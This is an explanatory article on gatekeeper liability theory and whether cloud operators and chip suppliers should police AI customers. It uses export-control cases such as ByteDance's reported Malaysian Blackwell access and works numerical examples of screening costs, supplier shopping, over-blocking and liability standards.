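# Gatekeeper liability theory and the case for enlisting cloud and chip companies in AI oversight

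## The AI supply chain and the idea of enforcement by third parties

Under gatekeeper liability, a court or regulator penalizes a private party for failing to prevent someone else's misconduct that it could have disrupted by withholding a service, a good or an approval. Scholars of law and economics developed the theory with auditors, lawyers and banks in mind, and later applied it to internet companies. A newer question is whether it also suits companies that make AI chips, rent them out or train models on them.

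A planned data center in Malaysia shows the role of third parties in the AI supply chain. US export controls keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips out of China, but ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of them in Malaysia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. ByteDance would rent the chips from Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company that a group of investors set up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani would buy 500 rack-sized computers, with 72 chips in each, from the server maker Aivres. The Decoder also reports that Aolani had been leasing ByteDance servers with an older Nvidia chip, the H100, since February 2025.

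The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was then running about $100 million worth, a spokesman told the Journal in remarks that The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports* repeated, so the plan meant growing about 25-fold for the sake of one customer. Who would pay for this was not completely clear, as Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* noted. Nvidia's position was that ByteDance could lawfully use such a cluster as long as its builders had complied with the export controls. That was plausible, because the rules at the time restricted where sellers could ship advanced chips and not necessarily who could use them through a cloud abroad, a gap that TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* called a central weakness. (A US rule of November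 2026, the subject of Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, now curbs this kind of remote access.)

If the US government wants to prevent such deals, it has to decide whom to hold responsible, and no candidate is ideal. The government wants to keep the chips from ByteDance, but ByteDance is Chinese, and American courts can reach only part of its business. Aolani controls the machines and could refuse ByteDance as a customer, but it is young, foreign and, on the reported figures, dependent on ByteDance for nearly all of its planned growth. Aivres and Nvidia are American companies with a lot to lose, but neither deals with ByteDance in this transaction.

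### Who sells what to whom

The chain starts with the **chip designer**. Nvidia, the best known, designs processors for AI work and sells them to server makers and large data-center operators. It buys the finished chips from a **foundry**, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Nvidia's main foundry is the Taiwanese company TSMC.

**Server makers** build the chips into working machines and sell these to data center operators, either directly or through **distributors**, who resell hardware. In an earlier Indonesian deal, the server maker Aivres bought Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold 32 server racks, holding about 2,300 of them, to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*. Inspur, a Chinese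 firm that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023, owns one-third of Aivres's parent company. A seller in the middle of the chain may therefore have ties to the people a rule is meant to stop.

The **data-center and cloud operator** is next in the supply chain. It runs the machines and rents out compute, the processing power that developers need to train and run AI models. Its customers range from AI developers to ordinary businesses. According to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), many developers rent because advanced models need data centers with tens of thousands of specialized chips, and the upfront cost of building one is very large. The biggest operators, known as hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Some operators, such as Meta, mostly serve themselves. The 2024 paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, counts these as compute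 providers too, so that an AI company cannot escape a rule by labeling its own use as internal.

The **AI developer** rents or owns compute and uses it to train models. It may sell access to a model, license it to other companies, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download and run. A **model API provider** lets customers send requests to a model over a network and get answers without receiving the model. The provider is often the developer, but a cloud operator can also host a model that someone else trained. The customers are software companies that build products on the model, as well as individuals. This business differs from renting out chips because a customer who rents hardware decides what runs on it, while an API customer can only send requests to a model that the provider controls. Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made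 models from their definition of a compute provider.

The last party in the chain is the **end user**, the person or organization that uses the model, whether to draft a contract or to write malicious software.

One company can hold several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells access to those models. This complicates any plan to make businesses at one stage of the supply chain oversee those at the next, since both may have the same owner. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at the hyperscalers or in partnership with them, so the overlap affects the customers that regulators care about most.

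### Four kinds of wrongdoing

"AI misuse" is too loose a term to be much help in choosing a gatekeeper, because a firm that could easily stop one sort of misconduct may have no means of noticing another. Four kinds need separating:

- (a) A barred foreign firm obtains compute.
- (b) A known developer breaks a safety or reporting rule.
- (c) An unknown actor trains a dangerous model.
- (d) A user misuses a finished model.

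In (a), the wrong is getting the compute at all, whatever the firm then does with it. ByteDance reportedly wanted the Malaysian cluster for research outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world, and a rule of this type would apply even if all those uses were harmless. What counts as (a) also depends heavily on how the government writes the rule. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup working on AI for finance and health, gained access to the Indonesian chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* treats the arrangement as legal and notes that INF Tech was not on the US Entity List, the government's blacklist of foreign organizations. The US government did not want Blackwell chips sold to China, but its rules did not prohibit this route when the deal came to light.

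In (b), the authorities know who the developer is and where to find it, but have difficulty learning what it has done. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on their most powerful models. Such an order works only if someone can tell when a report is missing or false. Heim and colleagues argue that governments are badly placed to do this because most frontier development happens inside private companies, oversight often depends on what those companies choose to disclose, and their incentives to obscure the facts are growing.

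In (c), the regulator knows of no developer it could contact. The actor might be a criminal group, or a customer who rents chips under a false name without saying what they are for. The regulator would have to discover the training before it could apply any rule to it, and the businesses that supplied the hardware may be the only ones with a record of the customer.

By the time someone misuses a model, its training is over. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing emails needs very little compute, perhaps no more than any other subscriber. The chip company may have sold the chips years earlier, to a buyer with thousands of lawful customers. If anyone can see the misuse as it happens, it is probably whoever is running the model. If the fraudster has downloaded the weights and runs them on a private machine, nobody else may be able to see it.

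The categories can overlap. A barred firm that hides behind a shell company and then trains a dangerous model has committed both (a) and (c). The AI developer is the primary wrongdoer (the party that commits the misconduct) in (b), but in (d) it may be the best available gatekeeper against its own customers.

### Direct enforcement and enforcement by third parties

Most law works by direct enforcement, in which the state identifies the primary wrongdoer and punishes it, as when a police officer fines a speeding driver. To deter anyone this way, the state has to find the wrongdoer, have power over it, and threaten a penalty large enough to matter to it. A large AI developer with offices, revenue and a reputation meets these conditions fairly well, so direct enforcement is the natural starting point for regulating it. Direct enforcement looks much weaker against an anonymous customer or a foreign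 firm that keeps its assets at home.

In third-party enforcement, the state enlists a party whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs and relies on that party to refuse it, or at least to report what it sees. Pharmacists, for example, refuse to hand over controlled drugs to people who have no prescription, and the police usually don't get involved. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term "gatekeepers" for private parties that can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation.

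The state can enlist a gatekeeper in two ways, and debates about AI often run them together.

Gatekeeper liability penalizes a third party for failing to prevent someone else's misconduct. Many US states have "dram shop" laws of this kind. If a bar serves a customer who is obviously drunk, and the customer then injures someone on the drive home, the victim can sue the bar as well as the driver. The bar's owner decides how to avoid that liability, whether by training the staff, hiring someone for the door or closing earlier.

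A gatekeeper duty is an obligation to carry out particular tasks, and regulators enforce it whether or not any harm follows. Heim and colleagues describe how aviation rules require airlines to keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding in specified circumstances. An airline that skips the identity check has broken the rule even if every passenger was honest and the flight was uneventful. International standards against money laundering set out similar obligations for banks, and laws against child sexual abuse material already require cloud operators to detect and report it.

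Under the Malaysian plan, a liability rule would penalize Aolani if a barred firm used its chips and Aolani could have prevented it, but would let Aolani decide how to screen its customers. A duty would require Aolani to identify each customer, find out who owned it and perhaps file reports, and a regulator could fine Aolani for an incomplete file even if the client was lawful. Liability gives the gatekeeper a reason to care about the result, including risks that no regulator has thought of, but the penalty comes only after the harm, and someone has to trace that harm back to the gatekeeper. A duty can start working immediately, but a firm may complete every form and still let the wrong customer through.

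Some rules are hard to classify as either direct or third-party enforcement. Punishing a company that ships a restricted chip without an export license resembles direct enforcement, because the company itself has broken the law. In substance, though, the license requirement is a gatekeeper duty on the seller, because the government is concerned with who gets the chip rather than with the sale itself. Its success depends on how much the seller can find out about the buyer and the buyer's customers.

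### The other meaning of "gatekeeper"

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense, to mean a large digital platform that provides an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The worry is that the platform will abuse that position. A designated platform faces limits on favoring its own products, must let customers move their data, and must work with rival services. Foo describes these obligations in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* as aimed at curbing market power. The DMA does not require platforms to stop their customers from committing crimes.

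The confusion is a current problem because the EU is applying the term to cloud operators. In a press release of June 25, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate both AWS and Azure as gatekeepers. It had not confirmed a final decision as of December 6, 2026, but *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources say that it will name both.

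Objections to the move concern size and market structure. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that neither service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, which lawmakers designed for consumer platforms, and that neither has the market share of more than 40 percent that EU competition law associates with dominance. These measures don't show whether a company can stop a wrongdoer. Aolani, with its $100 million of hardware, is far too small to interest a competition regulator, yet it was the one company in the ByteDance plan that could have refused the customer.

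The two policies may even conflict. The DMA is supposed to make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. That is good for competition, but it would also make it easier for a customer to move to another provider after a careful one has refused them.

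## Four conditions for making a third party responsible

If one careful cloud operator refuses a customer and another accepts it, the refusal has prevented nothing. Kraakman had problems of this sort in mind when he set out his theory in 1986. He saw gatekeeper liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers, and gave four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes in full. In slightly plainer words, they are:

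1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter".
2. Companies have too little reason of their own to act as gatekeepers.
3. The gatekeepers can and will reliably prevent the misconduct, whatever wrongdoers would prefer and whatever other suppliers the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, because a company that has to be suspicious of its customers will suspect the lawful ones too. The conditions help a government decide whom to enlist, but, as Huang (2023) points out in *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior*, they offer little guidance on what the gatekeeper must then do or how strict its liability should be.

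### Penalties that cannot deter the wrongdoer

Kraakman started from the premise that direct enforcement would nearly always be enough if the state could raise penalties at no cost and people always responded to them. A rational offender compares the gain from an offense with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose a firm can make $10 million by breaking a rule and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. A fine of $50 million gives an expected penalty of only $5 million, so the firm breaks the rule. A fine above $100 million should stop it.

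Huang explains why a government can't, in practice, save money on policing by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously, even though this reasoning suggests it could. If the firm owns only $3 million, it can't pay a larger fine (it is "judgment-proof"), so at a 10 percent risk of being caught, its expected penalty can't exceed $300,000. The state can threaten prison instead or try to catch more offenders, but both are expensive. And if minor offenses carry drastic prison sentences, an offender has little reason to stop at a minor one.

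An offender can be judgment-proof without being poor. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) point out that people who misuse online platforms are often anonymous or beyond the reach of US law. They cite a case against Russian defendants, including the company Concord Management, that US prosecutors dropped in 2020. The defendants had "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction", so a trial would have achieved little.

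If penalties already deter wrongdoers, adding a gatekeeper mostly wastes money, because the gatekeeper has to check everyone, including the people whom the threat of a fine keeps honest. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, discusses a similar question about employers, whom the common law makes liable for harm their employees cause at work. The standard argument for that rule is that employees usually can't pay. Where they can, he writes, it is better to leave them liable. Shifting liability to someone who can't supervise them may even reduce safety, because the people causing the harm then expect to bear less of the cost.

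### Companies with too little reason of their own to act

Some companies police their customers without any legal pressure. An auditor that misses a fraud damages its reputation, which makes investors warier of its other clients, and those clients may switch auditors. An auditor with a good reputation can charge more. *Market Lessons for Gatekeepers* (Choi, 1998) argues that in many situations, contracts alone should give companies that certify quality enough reason to screen accurately. In such a market, a new liability rule would mostly add legal expense to checks the companies already make.

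Spier and Van Loo observe that the market gives a platform some reason to protect its own users, who may leave if it is dangerous, but much less reason to protect people they call involuntary bystanders. When a fake explicit video of Taylor Swift spread online, for example, she could not have avoided the harm by staying off social media. The platform may even profit from the person causing the harm, who attracts attention and looks at advertisements.

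A cloud operator is in a similar position. It has good reason to stop a customer who doesn't pay or who attacks its network. If a customer uses the chips to build something that injures people elsewhere, the operator may lose little and still get paid. Its reputation gives it some reason to care, though probably more if it is well known than if it is a new company with one large client.

### Gatekeepers that can and will block the misconduct

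The third condition contains three separate requirements: the power to block, the willingness to block, and resistance to gatekeeper shopping.

Power is the easiest condition to recognize. The gatekeeper must control something the wrongdoer needs and be able to withhold it before the harm occurs. A landlord could evict a fraudster, but that probably wouldn't stop the fraud, because the fraudster could work from home. A company that rents out equipment can withhold it at any time during the contract, whereas a seller can do so only until delivery.

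Willingness is harder, because refusing a customer means losing the customer's money. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists gatekeepers' financial dependence on the clients they are supposed to monitor among the well-known flaws of the approach. At worst, the gatekeeper is captured and tolerates misconduct because it can't afford to lose the business. Aolani, the cloud company in the Malaysian plan, would have had to give up nearly all its planned growth to refuse ByteDance.

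Even a penalty that makes it more expensive to keep a bad client than to lose one may not solve this. Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, doubts that gatekeepers are so calculating. He distinguishes independent gatekeepers, such as auditors, from dependent ones, such as lawyers, whose job is to promote the client's ends. Drawing on psychological research, he argues that dependent gatekeepers judge their clients less rigorously because of biases they are not aware of. A lawyer who sincerely believes that a client is honest won't respond much to a penalty for helping dishonest ones.

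It also matters which party depends more on the other. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) compares two arrangements involving Facebook. In one, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign, and Facebook could have responded by hiring another. In the other, Facebook itself has to police the companies that build apps for its platform, and it can cut them off, which can ruin them. Among cloud customers, a startup that has built its whole product on one of the largest clouds probably needs the operator more than the operator needs the startup. Aolani, however, needed ByteDance's business more than ByteDance needed Aolani's cloud.

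Even a powerful and willing gatekeeper will achieve little if the wrongdoer can go elsewhere. Kraakman wrote in 1998 that the success of gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". Their search for a more accommodating supplier is called gatekeeper shopping. Some suppliers don't check their customers, perhaps because checking is expensive, and a detailed duty that applies to the whole industry can help with that. Others check, find the problem and take the money anyway, and the government needs penalties and inspections to deal with them. Neither remedy works on suppliers in countries where the rule doesn't apply. The government then has to persuade those countries to adopt the rule or find a gatekeeper further up the supply chain, such as whoever sells the suppliers their equipment.

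Some wrongdoers can do without a gatekeeper. Zittrain describes how early file-sharing services relied on a central company that a court could order to stop copyright infringement. Later software connected users directly to one another, often with no central service to shut down.

Clients as a group may also stop tolerating gatekeepers. Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, examines lawyers who refuse to file lawsuits meant only to harass a competitor. He asks whether lawyers can detect such suits, whether they will want to stop them, and whether their clients will let them. He attributes the decline of this gatekeeping to clients, although he admits he has no reliable data showing that it ever flourished.

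Shopping can also lead to too much screening. Huang imagines two competing banks that both screen for money launderers at the level that is best for society. Each can gain by becoming slightly stricter than the other, because some launderers will then move to its rival. The rival responds by becoming stricter too, and both end up spending more than they should. Driving launderers to a rival is worth a lot to a bank but possibly nothing to anyone else.

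### Detection at a reasonable cost

A gatekeeper that can't tell wrongdoers from lawful customers has to refuse people at random or accept everyone. The law therefore needs a gatekeeper that can get the information to tell them apart, and has to give that gatekeeper a reason to look for it.

Liability doesn't always give a third party an incentive to look for misconduct. Kraakman's 1998 article describes an argument by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen about firms that are strictly liable for their employees' crimes. A firm that investigates its staff will prevent some crimes, which reduces its expected liability. It will also find evidence of crimes it failed to prevent, which increases the chance that a court will hold it liable for them. If the second effect is larger, the firm does better by not investigating. The same could be true of a cloud operator whose monitoring records would be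 the main evidence against it.

"Reasonable cost" covers more than the salaries of the people doing the checks. Lawful customers have to fill in forms, wait for approval and sometimes accept a mistaken refusal. A gatekeeper that pays for every wrongdoer it lets in, and pays nothing for the honest customers it turns away, has an obvious reason to refuse anyone who looks unusual. (Liability can affect prices as well, and Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, weighs such effects on the market against the incentives that liability creates.)

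### Bouncers, chaperones and whistleblowers

How much a gatekeeper needs to know depends on the role the law gives it. Kraakman distinguished three roles, and the discussion below relies on Zittrain's summary of them.

A bouncer refuses customers who are bad "along simple dimensions". It needs a reliable way to identify customers and a clear rule to check them against, such as a minimum age or a government blacklist, but it doesn't need to understand their plans. This makes the role cheap to perform but fairly easy to defeat with a false name, a shell company or a clean record.

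A chaperone monitors the customer throughout their relationship and tries to influence its behavior. Accountants and lawyers can do this because they know the rules and come to know their clients' businesses. Unlike a bouncer, a chaperone can catch a customer who was honest at first and later became dishonest. But it needs far more information, and a long relationship tends to make it sympathetic to the customer or dependent on it. Laby notes that US rules require audit partners to rotate off a client's account for this reason.

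Whistleblowers report suspected misconduct to the authorities. They need to recognize suspicious signs but can leave investigators to find out what they mean. Van Loo notes that Kraakman contrasted whistleblowers with gatekeepers in the strict sense, since a company that only files a report hasn't withheld anything from the wrongdoer.

Reporting also depends on someone being able to act on the report. Huang recommends it over refusal when severe penalties are the better way to deter the misconduct. A heavier penalty makes each report more damaging to the wrongdoer, but it may make no difference to someone who was turned away at the door and never charged with anything. It follows that reporting is more useful against people whom the state can punish, and refusal against people whom it can't. An anonymous group overseas may not care much about a report to the US government, but it does need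 the chips. (The report may still be useful if the government uses it to warn other suppliers.)

The law can change a company's role by changing who supplies the information about wrongdoing. Zittrain gives the example of an online message board. An operator that is liable for every defamatory post has to act as a chaperone and judge whether its users are telling the truth. If the operator only has to remove posts after a complaint, it is closer to a bouncer, and the injured person detects the defamation. Similarly, a cloud operator has a much easier job if the government gives it an up-to-date blacklist than if it has to work out for itself which customers are dangerous.

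### The cheapest cost avoider, and aiding and abetting

People sometimes confuse gatekeeper liability with two older legal ideas about who should pay for a harm.

The first condition, from the economics of accidents, places liability on the **cheapest cost avoider**, meaning whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. If a factory can prevent a fire with a $100 valve and its neighbors would have to spend $10,000 on fireproof walls, the factory should be liable.

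With deliberate misconduct, the least-cost avoider is usually the wrongdoer. As Spier and Van Loo say, it costs a malicious user nothing to refrain from uploading a fake video, whereas the platform has to pay for software or staff to find it. Mann and Belzley, cited in MacCarthy (2010), instead call internet intermediaries the least-cost avoiders, arguing that they can find wrongdoers more easily than governments can. The two pairs reach different answers because Spier and Van Loo compare the costs of not doing harm, while Mann and Belzley compare the costs of enforcing the law.

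Kraakman's conditions avoid this ambiguity because they start from the failure of direct enforcement. They can also lead to the conclusion that nobody should be a gatekeeper. A search for the cheapest avoider always identifies one, since some company in any group must have the lowest costs, even if none of them can do much about the problem.

**Aiding and abetting** is a form of shared guilt that depends on the helper's state of mind. Laby gives the example of an accountant, who can be liable for aiding a fraud if they knew about it or recklessly disregarded it. Companies that provide ordinary services to the public are much less likely to be liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court found that social media companies had not aided and abetted Islamic State terrorist attacks by using algorithms that matched users with the group's content.

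Gatekeeper liability can apply to a company that knew nothing about a harm, if it could have found out and prevented it. Suppose a cloud operator rents thousands of chips to a customer without asking who the customer is, and the customer turns out to be a criminal group. The operator's ignorance may be a good defense against a charge of aiding the group, but under a gatekeeper rule the operator could be liable for failing to find out.

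### A worked example

The following formula and all its numbers are this reference's own illustration, and not estimates of real costs. A cloud operator has to check its customers before renting chips to them. The net benefit to society is:

Net benefit = N × [w·d·(1−e)·H − c − (1−w)·f·L]

The symbols have these meanings and, to begin with, these values:

- N is the number of customers: 1,000.
- w is the share of them who are wrongdoers: 1 percent.
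- d is the share of wrongdoers whom the check detects and blocks: 60 percent.
- e is the share of blocked wrongdoers who then find another supplier: 50 percent.
- H is the harm that each wrongdoer would do: $50 million.
- c is the cost of checking one customer: $20,000.
- f is the share of lawful customers whom the operator wrongly refuses: 2 percent.
- L is the loss from each wrongful refusal: $1 million.

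Ten of the 1,000 customers are wrongdoers. The check blocks six of them, but three of those six get what they want elsewhere, so it stops three wrongdoers and prevents $150 million of harm. The checks cost $20 million. The operator also refuses about 20 of its 990 lawful customers, which costs $19.8 million. The net benefit is about $110 million.

Now suppose that only e changes, because it becomes easier or harder to find another supplier:

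| Blocked wrongdoers served elsewhere (e) | Wrongdoers stopped, on average | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | $300m | +$260m |
| 50% | 3 | $150m | +$110m |
| 80% | 1.2 | $60m | +$20m |
| 87% | 0.8 | $39m | about zero |
| 95% | 0.3 | $15m | −$25m |

The operator does the same work in every row and catches the same six people. At 95 percent, society is worse off than if the operator had checked nobody. The operator may not notice, because if it were liable for all the harm its customers did, turning away those six people would still spare it $300 million in liability, so it would keep checking. This is a numerical example of Huang's point about the two banks.

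The result also depends on how common wrongdoers are. With e back at 50 percent but only one wrongdoer per 1,000 customers, the program again loses about $25 million, because the operator still has to check all the other customers. It breaks even at about 2.7 wrongdoers per 1,000.

If the potential harm is very large, the checks can be worthwhile even when most blocked wrongdoers find another supplier. When 95 percent do, the checks still pay for themselves if each wrongdoer would do more than about $133 million of harm. But shopping still matters when the danger is great, because the checks have no benefit if every blocked wrongdoer is served elsewhere, and nobody can measure precisely how close a real market is to that point.

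The formula leaves out wrongdoers who hear about the checks and never apply, which makes the program look worse than it is. It also counts all the harm prevented as a benefit of the rule. If ordinary fines would have deterred some of the wrongdoers, or if the operator would have checked them anyway, the rule has achieved less than the table indicates. These two possibilities correspond to Kraakman's conditions on penalties and private incentives.

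### Which AI wrongdoers can penalties deter?

The four kinds of AI wrongdoing look very different under the condition that penalties fail to deter.

The case for a gatekeeper is strongest against an unknown actor who trains a dangerous model. If the actor has almost no chance of being caught, no realistic penalty is large enough to deter them, so the condition on penalties is easily met. But the actor's anonymity also makes the wrongdoing harder for the compute supplier to detect, which makes the condition of detection at a reasonable cost harder to meet.

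A barred foreign firm that obtains compute is usually easier to identify, but may be impossible to punish if its assets, managers and customers are all abroad. The argument is weaker for a company like ByteDance, which has something to lose in the United States. People may also disagree about whether the misconduct is "serious", as Kraakman's condition requires. Those who consider any advanced chip held by a Chinese firm a threat will say it is, but someone who sees only a video company running its recommendation software may not think it worth checking thousands of other customers.

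Some users who misuse a finished model are easier to deter than others. An office worker who uses a model to forge an expense claim has a salary and an address, so the threat of prosecution probably works about as well as it did before AI. A fraud ring operating from another country under stolen names is much more like the anonymous wrongdoers that Spier and Van Loo describe. The case for a gatekeeper depends on how many harmful users resemble the fraud ring, so it will differ from one kind of misuse to another.

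The case for a gatekeeper is weakest when an identified, solvent developer breaks a safety or reporting rule, since direct enforcement can reach both the company and its managers. A low chance of detection isn't enough to justify a gatekeeper, because a larger fine can compensate for it when the developer has the money. If a developer saves $20 million by skipping a required test and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, a fine of more than $200 million would deter it. The government can also raise the chance of detection through audits or by protecting employees who report violations. It might reasonably ask a cloud operator for records that would show whether the developer's reports were true. That is a limited whistleblower duty, much narrower than liability for whatever the developer does.

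### Catastrophes larger than the developer's assets

Even a developer worth tens of billions of dollars, though solvent for most purposes, is judgment-proof against a catastrophe that costs trillions. Kraakman's 1998 article supports this argument up to a point. It reports broad agreement among economists that the case for making an employer liable gets stronger as the gap widens between the employee's assets and the potential cost of the harm. By that logic, a developer's wealth should be measured against the damage it could do.

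In a hypothetical case, a developer has assets of $50 billion. Skipping a precaution that costs $200 million would create a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking. But the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. The reply is therefore right that liability for the disaster itself won't deter the developer.

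It doesn't follow that someone else should be liable, because a cloud operator can't pay $1 trillion either. If it also had $50 billion, the two companies together would face an expected loss of $100 million, still only half the cost of the precaution.

The government can do better by penalizing the developer for skipping the precaution, whether or not a disaster follows. Suppose a regulator has a 25 percent chance of discovering the omission. A fine above $800 million would then cost the developer more, on average, than taking the precaution, and the developer could pay it. In this example, fines fail to deter the omission only if the chance of discovery falls below 0.4 percent, because the necessary fine would then exceed the developer's $50 billion. The government can also threaten prison, a penalty that doesn't depend on anyone's wealth. Kraakman describes a proposal by the economists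 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell to use criminal penalties on employees whose limited assets shield them from lawsuits, and the same reasoning could apply to executives who conceal a danger.

This answer assumes that the developer still has something to lose when it makes the decision. A company near bankruptcy may not, and Kraakman cites research suggesting that corporate liability has little effect on senior managers in that position when they act to save themselves. A rich company might also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Schwarcz, in *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, describes a dispute over how much companies use techniques like this. Lynn LoPucki argued that they were eroding corporate liability, and James White replied that the data showed no increase in their use. If a developer did use such a subsidiary, the government could try to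 make the parent company responsible for it. If that failed, the subsidiary would count as judgment-proof, and the argument for checks by its suppliers would be much stronger.

The size of the possible harm also matters. When a single failure could cost $1 trillion and nobody can undo it, relying entirely on one regulator and one set of fines is uncomfortable, and a second line of defense may be worth having even if it rarely catches anything. In the worked example, too, a large enough H can justify checks that are expensive and miss many violations. However large the harm, though, the gatekeeper must be able to see whether a developer has skipped its precautions, and a supplier can't do that if it knows only how many chips the developer has rented.

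## The costs of gatekeeper liability and the choice of legal standard

A court can hold a cloud operator liable for what its customers do even if the operator cannot see it. The operator would then treat the liability as a business cost and raise its prices to cover it. Most customers are lawful, so lawful customers would pay most of the increase.

### Who leaves when the price goes up

Hamdani analyzed this price effect in 2003, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Many people at the time supported holding accountants, underwriters and lawyers liable for their clients' frauds, but there was much less understanding of how far that liability should go. Hamdani argued that, because clients differ in their intentions, higher prices may drive out only the law-abiding ones instead of deterring wrongdoers.

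Suppose a gatekeeper has 100 clients, and 10 of them are wrongdoers who will each cost it 100 in liability. It can't tell which ones they are, so it spreads the expected 1,000 across all its clients by adding 10 to each bill. The 90 honest clients each value the service at only 8 more than the old price, so they all leave. Only the 10 wrongdoers remain, so the surcharge has to rise to 100 each.

The outcome then depends on how much the wrongdoers gain from misconduct. If each gains 150, they all pay the surcharge and still come out 50 ahead. In that case, the liability has driven out every honest client without stopping any misconduct. If each gains only 50, the wrongdoers leave too and the market closes.

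In this example, closing the market is better than having no liability. If each wrongdoer's liability equals the harm it does, closing the market prevents 1,000 of harm, while honest clients lose 720 in benefits (90 times 8). It is more worrying if the wrongdoers stay. That seems quite likely for AI chips, since a barred firm with few other sources of compute will probably accept a larger surcharge than a university lab on a fixed grant.

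Customers don't all value a service equally, so they would rarely all leave at once. Suppose the honest clients' surplus (what they would pay above the old price) is spread evenly between 0 and 40. The surcharge then settles at about 15. Around 34 of the 90 honest clients leave, and the other 56 share the bill with the wrongdoers, who all stay. Even if every honest client had a surplus of 12 and stayed, they would pay 900 of the 1,000, and the surcharge of 10 wouldn't deter anyone who gains 50 from misconduct.

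In Hamdani's analysis, liability also has a benefit because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to monitor clients and stop their misconduct. Suppose the gatekeeper can check each of the original 100 clients at a cost of 2, and the checks identify eight of the 10 wrongdoers. It spends 200 on checks and still faces 200 in liability for the two it missed. Spread over the 92 clients it accepts, the total of 400 comes to about 4.3 each, which the honest clients will pay. The checks prevent 800 of harm at a cost of 200.

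The check has to catch at least five wrongdoers to keep the honest clients. If it catches only four, the surcharge is about 8.3 and the honest clients leave, as they would without a check. The case for liability therefore depends heavily on how well a gatekeeper can tell wrongdoers from honest clients, and a company that can't do so should probably not face liability for all the harm its clients cause.

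### Over-blocking

The example assumes that the check never rejects an honest client. Real checks will reject some, and liability gives the gatekeeper too little reason to avoid such mistakes.

Suppose the gatekeeper sells at a fixed price and makes a profit of 1 on each client. An applicant has a 5 percent chance of being a wrongdoer who would do 100 of harm. Accepting the applicant would earn the gatekeeper 1 but add 5 to its expected liability, so it refuses. If the applicant is honest, which is 95 percent likely, the service is worth 8 to the applicant and 1 to the gatekeeper. The expected benefit is about 8.6 and the expected harm is 5, so society would be better off if the gatekeeper accepted the applicant.

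With these numbers, the gatekeeper turns away anyone whom it thinks more than 1 percent likely to be a wrongdoer. The socially sensible cutoff is about 8 percent. Everyone in between is a victim of **over-blocking**, the refusal of lawful customers to avoid liability for unlawful ones. (Banks that drop whole categories of customers to reduce their legal risk, a practice known as de-risking, are a familiar example.)

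A gatekeeper that could charge this applicant a risk premium of 5 would accept the business, and an honest applicant would pay the premium. Over-blocking is therefore worst where prices are fixed or where refusing a doubtful customer costs the gatekeeper less than investigating. A cloud operator would be especially likely to refuse a new company with no track record or a foreign research group with an unfamiliar name. Neither would have much reason to sue, and the operator would lose only its profit on the sale.

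### What each legal standard makes a gatekeeper do

A legislature can change these incentives by choosing when the gatekeeper has to pay. Under **strict liability**, it pays for the harm however careful it was. Under **negligence**, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under an **actual knowledge** standard, it pays only if it knew about the misconduct and served the client anyway. A **fixed duty with a safe harbor** lists the steps the gatekeeper must take and protects it from liability if it takes them.

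The table applies these standards to the 100 clients above and assumes that the gatekeeper picks whatever is cheapest for it. As before, the available check costs 2 per client and catches eight of the 10 wrongdoers. The last row assumes that the law prescribes an outdated check, which costs the same but catches only three.

| Standard | Gatekeeper's cheapest response | Spending on checks | Remaining harm | Added cost per client accepted |
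|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Check everyone | 200 | 200 | 4.3 |
| Negligence, where courts expect the check | Check everyone | 200 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Actual knowledge | Check nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Fixed duty, good check | Do the check | 200 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Fixed duty, outdated check | Do the outdated check | 200 | 700 | 2.1 |

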